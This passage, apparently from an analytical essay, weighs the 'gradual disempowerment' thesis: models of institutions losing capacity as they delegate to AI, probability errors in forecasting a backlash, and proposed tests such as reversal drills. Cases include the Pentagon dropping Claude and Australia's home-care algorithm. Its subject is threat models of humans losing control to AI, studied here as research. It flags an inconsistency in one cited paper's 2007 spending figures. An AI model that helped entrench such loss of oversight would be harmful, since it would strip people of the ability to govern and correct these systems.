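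A fine of 3 for unchecked work would solve the law firms' problem, since checking would then always have the higher payoff. Hila expects organisations to write such rules once the effects of mass delegation become visible, but the equations take institutions as given and don't model how rules arise. The model shows that enforced rules could break a lock-in, but not whether voters would get them.

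Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, comes closer to the worked model. Sahoo proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes cannot rebuild the human capacity to govern. In the paper's model, capacity shrinks each year by up to 8% because of delegation and by another 9% if people don't use it. An institution that had delegated everything would keep less than a sixth of its capacity after ten years. Sahoo's main estimate is that societies cross the threshold in 15 to 20 years, with a range of 8 to 50 years for other rates of decline.

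Sahoo argues that the conclusion is robust because every set of rates leads to the same end. But the basic equation has no way for capacity to grow, so changing the rates can only change how soon it runs out. Public anger in the model also has the opposite effect from the one sceptics expect, because it pushes institutions to respond faster, which they do by delegating more. This could happen if, for example, a scandal about slow asylum decisions led a minister to buy software. But the equations include no way for people angry about the software itself to get rid of it.

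The paper's historical evidence does not strengthen the argument. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% of all federal spending to 52%. The two figures for 2007 cannot both be right, because the federal government spent more than $2.5 trillion that year.

One of Sahoo's proposals, however, fits the worked model well. Constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that do long-term work would keep some human capacity in place whatever else happened, like the 25% minimum that removed the point of entrenchment above.

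*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) simulates a science-funding agency that brings in AI to review grant applications when scientists refuse to review them. Members of the public can accept this, reject it publicly or sue, and lawsuits can force the agency to use less AI. But the agency follows a fixed rule for how much AI to use, the level of political interference is set outside the model, and nobody can vote.

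Ray finds that an agency can lose the public's trust and keep processing applications anyway, so discontent alone doesn't guarantee reversal. Chance can also leave identical agencies in very different positions. With one way of modelling chance, every agency ended up with an unmanageable backlog, and chance affected only whether trust recovered. With a cruder method, about half recovered fully. The worked model leaves out chance, so it makes the point of entrenchment look much sharper than it would be in practice.

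*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) examines when the threat of members leaving keeps a leader honest. In its model, people can join a group, share its fixed costs and let a leader decide for them. If the cost is 100, each member of a group of five pays 20, and the leader's share rises to 25 if one member leaves. In a group of fifty, the leader's share rises only from 2 to about 2.04. The risk that one cheated member will leave therefore does little to deter the leader of a large group.

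The largest group, of size m, in which the threat of leaving works satisfies:

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / [g(1 − δᴸ)]

Here κ is the fixed cost, α is the chance that a cheated member finds out and leaves, and g is what the leader gains per round from cheating one member. Members must stay for L rounds, and δ is the chance that the group continues after each round. With κ = 100, α = 0.5, g = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 21 members if they can leave after one round, 10 if they must wait four and 5 if they must wait ten.

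Voters have an advantage over members of these groups because an election lets them all abandon a leader at once. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that collective exit, audits and legal penalties could keep leaders of larger groups honest. Their result about waiting still matters for governments. A ministry that signs a ten-year software contract gives up much of its power to threaten the supplier, even if the system works well at the time.

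In all these models, people lose leverage as a side effect of other choices, but in *Automation and Repression* the owners of capital can take it away deliberately. They come to prefer repression as automation advances because its cost is a fixed share of output, while keeping workers content with public spending becomes increasingly expensive. When the model starts with a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup. A coup is a seizure of power and so falls outside gradual disempowerment, but the result suggests that a backlash could provoke a more violent response just as it became effective.

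*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) considers a government deciding how to use AI when a successor with different aims may inherit the system. Standardised review rules make the system easier to run at scale, but they also make reviewers more predictable, so officials with access can learn what will pass. Voters who win a rule requiring human review should therefore also care who will operate it after the next election.

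The worked model is too optimistic in assuming that people regain their capacity as soon as delegation falls. In *The enrichment paradox*, people learn faster when they already have some skill, so an institution that has lost almost all its skill recovers very slowly. A government that cut delegation from 75% to 50% might still have officials as unprepared as they were at 75%. Voters would then have to act earlier than the worked model implies.

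### Mistakes in combining the conditions

The five conditions for a successful backlash share causes, so multiplying their probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate of the chance that all five hold. If each has a 60% chance of holding, multiplication gives about 8%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a dramatic AI failure that alarms the whole country. Each condition has a 90% chance of holding if the failure happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The average for each is still 60%, but the chance that all five hold is now about 30%, nearly four times as high.

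Shared causes can also make success less likely, as when mass unemployment raises anger but reduces the leverage workers get from strikes. If anger and leverage each have a 60% chance but tend to occur in different circumstances, the chance of both could be 27% instead of the 36% found by multiplying.

Both defenders and sceptics of the gradual disempowerment argument can make this mistake. Defenders can make a backlash look less likely by dividing it into more steps, and sceptics can do the same to disempowerment, which also needs several things to happen. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend finding separate evidence for each step and checking for shared weaknesses. They also warn that some steps may happen together. A court ruling, for example, could alert the public and create a binding rule on the same day.

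Another mistake is to treat one failed attempt as final. If voters have a 30% chance of success at each of four elections, and the results are independent, they have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. If their chances fall from 30% to 20%, 10% and 5% as they lose leverage, the chance of at least one success is still 52%. Both figures are probably too high, because the same party machine or lobby may defeat voters every time, which makes the results unlikely to be fully independent.

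A failed campaign can also give voters time for another attempt. In the version where delegation weakens the backlash, suppose that voters begin their campaign when delegation is at 60% and it collapses after a year. By then they have pushed delegation down to 43%, and it takes another 1.4 years to return to 60%. The campaign has delayed the rise past 60% by about 2.4 years, which may be enough to reach another election.

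## Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Sceptics and defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument disagree about measurable questions, such as how much power voters keep as delegation to AI grows. Most of the evidence so far fits both views, but the two sides should expect different results from the six tests below. The thresholds for these tests are judgement calls, so both sides should agree on them before seeing the results.

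| What to measure | Sceptics expect | Defenders expect | What should change a reasonable person's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cost for people to resume work after an office switches off its AI | Months, at a price voters accept | Years, or a switch to another AI system | Most offices regain their old standard within a year, or most fail even with extra money |
| Felt and measured influence, among the same people over several elections | The two fall together | Measured influence falls, but people feel no different | Measured influence falls by a fifth, and people do or don't feel it within two elections |
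| Salience of AI where delegation grows but bills and jobs don't change | It rises | It stays flat | A clear difference, or none, between heavily and lightly automated places after five years |
| What new AI laws restrict | More and more of them limit what AI may decide | Most concern buildings, money or copyright | By the end of 2028, several large states enforce limits on automated decisions about work or welfare, or almost none do |
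| How well majority opinion predicts AI law | As well as on other issues | Less well, especially where AI firms supply public revenue | Ten years of laws show a gap that widens with AI revenue, or no gap |
| Texas's limits on data centres | A law replaces the pause and lasts | Building resumes on much the same terms | The protections are in force, or gone, in January 2029 |

### Switching an AI system off

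The American military removed an AI model that many of its staff relied on. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon and its contractors six months to stop using its products, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). By then, staff were using Claude to search large datasets and write software, and parts of Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, depended on it.

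Some people went back to doing the work themselves. One official said staff were now searching some datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel. Others delayed, and the chief information officer of one federal agency was counting on a settlement before the deadline. A contractor warned that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that the heaviest users had the most to lose because they had learned Claude's weaknesses by trial and error. They might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

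The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The South Korean news site iNews24 reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October (Jeong, 2026).

So a large organisation can quickly give up an AI system its staff like if its leaders insist. But most of the work moved to other companies' AI models, and Michael concluded that the Pentagon should have used several models from the start. The case shows that the Pentagon could change suppliers, but it doesn't show that its people could manage without AI. The order also came from an appointed official rather than from voters.

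Governments have abandoned many simpler systems too. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused, cancelled or banned. Only 31 had been in use. Another 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, and the rest ended during development or testing. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to half of the 61 decisions. These cases are weaker evidence for the sceptics than their number suggests, because gradual disempowerment mostly concerns systems that work well.

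One of the 61 shows people taking work back from software. In 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting software accuse claimants of fraud on its own. The state then re-examined about 63,000 fraud findings from the previous two years. It overturned 85% of those that software had made alone and 44% of those in which staff had some part. People could evidently still judge the cases, but the 44% rate shows that involving a person does not guarantee a sound decision.

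A better test would use AI systems that work well. A government could choose offices at random, have their staff work without AI for one week each year, and record the backlog, errors and cost. If the results got worse every year, the offices would be approaching entrenchment. Chin and colleagues argue that staying in control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so the test should check all three steps. Staff might still be able to judge a benefit claim, for example, but no longer know how to find the claimant's records or issue a payment.

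Researchers would also need to separate the effects of AI from those of budget cuts. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An office like that might fail a drill even if AI had not weakened anyone's skills. Comparing it with offices that lost staff but did not adopt AI would show how much of the failure was due to delegation.

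### The Australian algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

A dispute in Australia will soon show whether a government can return authority to people who still have the skills to use it. Since November 2025, an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool has decided how much publicly funded home care older people receive. Human assessors collect the information, but they cannot change the result even when they think it is clinically wrong. A Senate inquiry heard that officials decided to remove the assessors' power to change results before the 2024–25 budget (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*).

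Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. The governing Labor party voted against an opposition bill to restore the override, but the Senate passed it, and the minister then promised his own solution (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). His department has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, but critics in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround* object that assessors still can't overrule the algorithm.

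In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he also found the department had not complied with two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier welfare scheme. He wants a law allowing officials to replace the tool's decision with their own. A Senate committee called for the same in November (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). So far the government has offered only a way to have exceptional cases reviewed, due to start in January 2027, and an independent review due to report by mid-2027.

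Almost everything here favours reversal. The people affected are sympathetic, the assessors are still in their jobs, and the opposition has taken up the cause. If assessors still cannot overrule the algorithm at the end of 2027, sceptics should become noticeably less confident. If they can by then, defenders need to concede only a little, because people were objecting to results they thought were wrong, as they did with Robodebt. The Ombudsman did not investigate how often the tool is wrong.

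### Measuring human influence

The other tests require some way to measure how much influence people have. In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues proposed several measures:

- **Economy:** AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the amount they spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** the share of popular content that AI produces, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are.
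- **Politics:** the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

Most of these measures track the spread of AI, which is easier to count than a loss of influence. A parliament that lets AI draft 90% of its laws has lost little influence if it could go back to human drafters next month, and it may have lost less than a parliament that lets AI draft 30% but has nobody else who could write them. Complexity is also a poor proxy, since tax codes were growing long before AI could write them. The last political measure comes closest to capturing a loss of influence, but it is also the vaguest. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the critical thresholds lie, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even for military AI, the field still needs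 a framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

A few related measures are in use. Anthropic regularly reports how often people hand Claude a whole task instead of working through it with Claude, and Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations tracks threats to individual judgement. The British government publishes records of algorithmic tools that public bodies use, which describe what each tool does and how people oversee it. These records would be much better evidence about entrenchment if each one also gave the date and result of the last drill without the tool.

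*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a good measure of power has to distinguish steering outcomes from being lucky. One existing measure, called POWER, is the value a person could expect to achieve, averaged over the goals they might have. Someone who would be richly rewarded whatever they did would score highly despite steering nothing. The citizens of a rich, well-run country whose elections changed nothing could score highly for the same reason.

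Another measure, called empowerment, avoids this problem by quantifying how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Suppose an election has four possible results. If each would lead to a different policy, the voters' choice can carry two bits of information about what the government will do. If all four would lead to the same policy, it carries none, however popular that policy is. But four trivially different policies would count as much as four very different ones, so researchers would also have to record how much voters cared about the differences.

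### Do people feel the loss, and do they vote on it?

In a 2023 OECD survey of 30 mostly rich countries, only about three in ten people said that people like them have a say in what their government does. Surveys like this can't show whether people would notice losing influence to AI, because the share was already low before much had been delegated to AI, and people's answers also depend on whose party is in power.

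A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could provide better evidence. Researchers could follow residents of several hundred towns that adopt AI at different times. They would ask residents how much say they had, and separately record how often a clear shift in local opinion changed what the council did. If councils became less responsive and residents felt less influential, sceptics would be right that people notice. If residents instead felt as influential as before, or more so because services had improved, defenders would be right.

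A similar comparison could show whether delegating decisions to AI, by itself, makes AI a more important issue to voters. Voters in November 2026 were reacting partly to electricity bills, so researchers would need places where AI took over many decisions but bills and employment hardly changed. Politicians make this harder by combining the issues in their campaigns. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, quotes Hinojosa, the Texas governor-elect, complaining that data centres were using up water and electricity and that "the people have no say". Pollsters could show some voters only the complaint about water and electricity and others only the one about having no say, then compare how many in each group changed their vote.

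### Do laws follow opinion, and do they last?

To see whether new laws restrict the delegation of decisions to AI, researchers should separately count the laws that limit what AI may decide and those that limit where companies may build. None of the 27 measures against data centres that voters passed in November limits what AI may decide. A law that requires human review should count as such a limit only if reviewers sometimes overrule the software.

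Political scientists have methods for testing whether public opinion predicts law. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with what different groups wanted. After they accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the questions, so few cases could show whose preferences mattered. AI policy may be a better test, because the public and the industry often want different things.

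The results would need a baseline. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in 2012 that American states' policies matched majority opinion only about half the time. If AI laws matched it about as often, defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis could not attribute the mismatch to AI, because it is a familiar weakness of democracy. They predict that laws will match majority opinion less often as governments come to depend on money from AI companies.

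Loudoun County in Virginia is an early counterexample to the claim that governments won't restrict an industry that gives them much of their revenue. It has the world's largest cluster of data centres and gets a large share of its tax revenue from them, yet in March 2025 its board ended developers' automatic right to build more in certain areas. A single county is weak evidence, though, and this rule covers the construction of data centres rather than the use of AI. A proper test would compare many governments over at least a decade and account for the possibility that places with a large AI industry also have more residents who want it to grow.

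Texas will provide a much earlier result. If a strong law replaces Hinojosa's promised pause in mid-2027, she will have kept her word. The regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027, and the next begins in January 2029, by which time it should be clear whether regulators enforced the law and whether developers got around it. The sceptics' case would be weaker if the session ended with no law, or if the state granted so many exemptions that construction continued as before. A lasting law would show that voters can restrict an industry, but not that they can restrict delegation.

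### Evidence that cannot decide the question

If the public stays quiet for ten years, both sides could claim to have been right. People may be content because they still have as much influence as they want, they may not have noticed losing it, or they may have given up. Researchers could test these explanations by telling a randomly chosen group exactly which decisions AI now makes and which ones their representatives could still take back. If that group became much more worried than people who weren't told, the silence probably came from ignorance. If not, they would be either content or resigned, and researchers could distinguish the two by asking whether they thought objecting would achieve anything.

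A successful backlash would also be ambiguous evidence. Before 2000, programmers warned that many computers would misread the new date. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. That did not show that the warnings were false, since they were a large part of why people made the repairs. Similarly, if Kulveit and colleagues helped frighten voters into limiting delegation to AI, the limits would not show that their account of the danger was mistaken, but would count against the claim that people could not respond in time.

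The most convincing evidence for the defenders would be a country that tried hard to take decisions back from AI and could not, but by then the evidence would be of little use to that country. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem would be dust from untarred roads. People understood what cars would do to cities only after they had built cities around cars.

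Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, which is a good reason to begin reversal drills before anyone is sure they are necessary. If a tax office fails a one-week drill in 2028, it can ask recently retired staff to come back and train their successors. A failure in 2045 would be much stronger evidence of entrenchment, but by then there might be no former staff left who could do the training.
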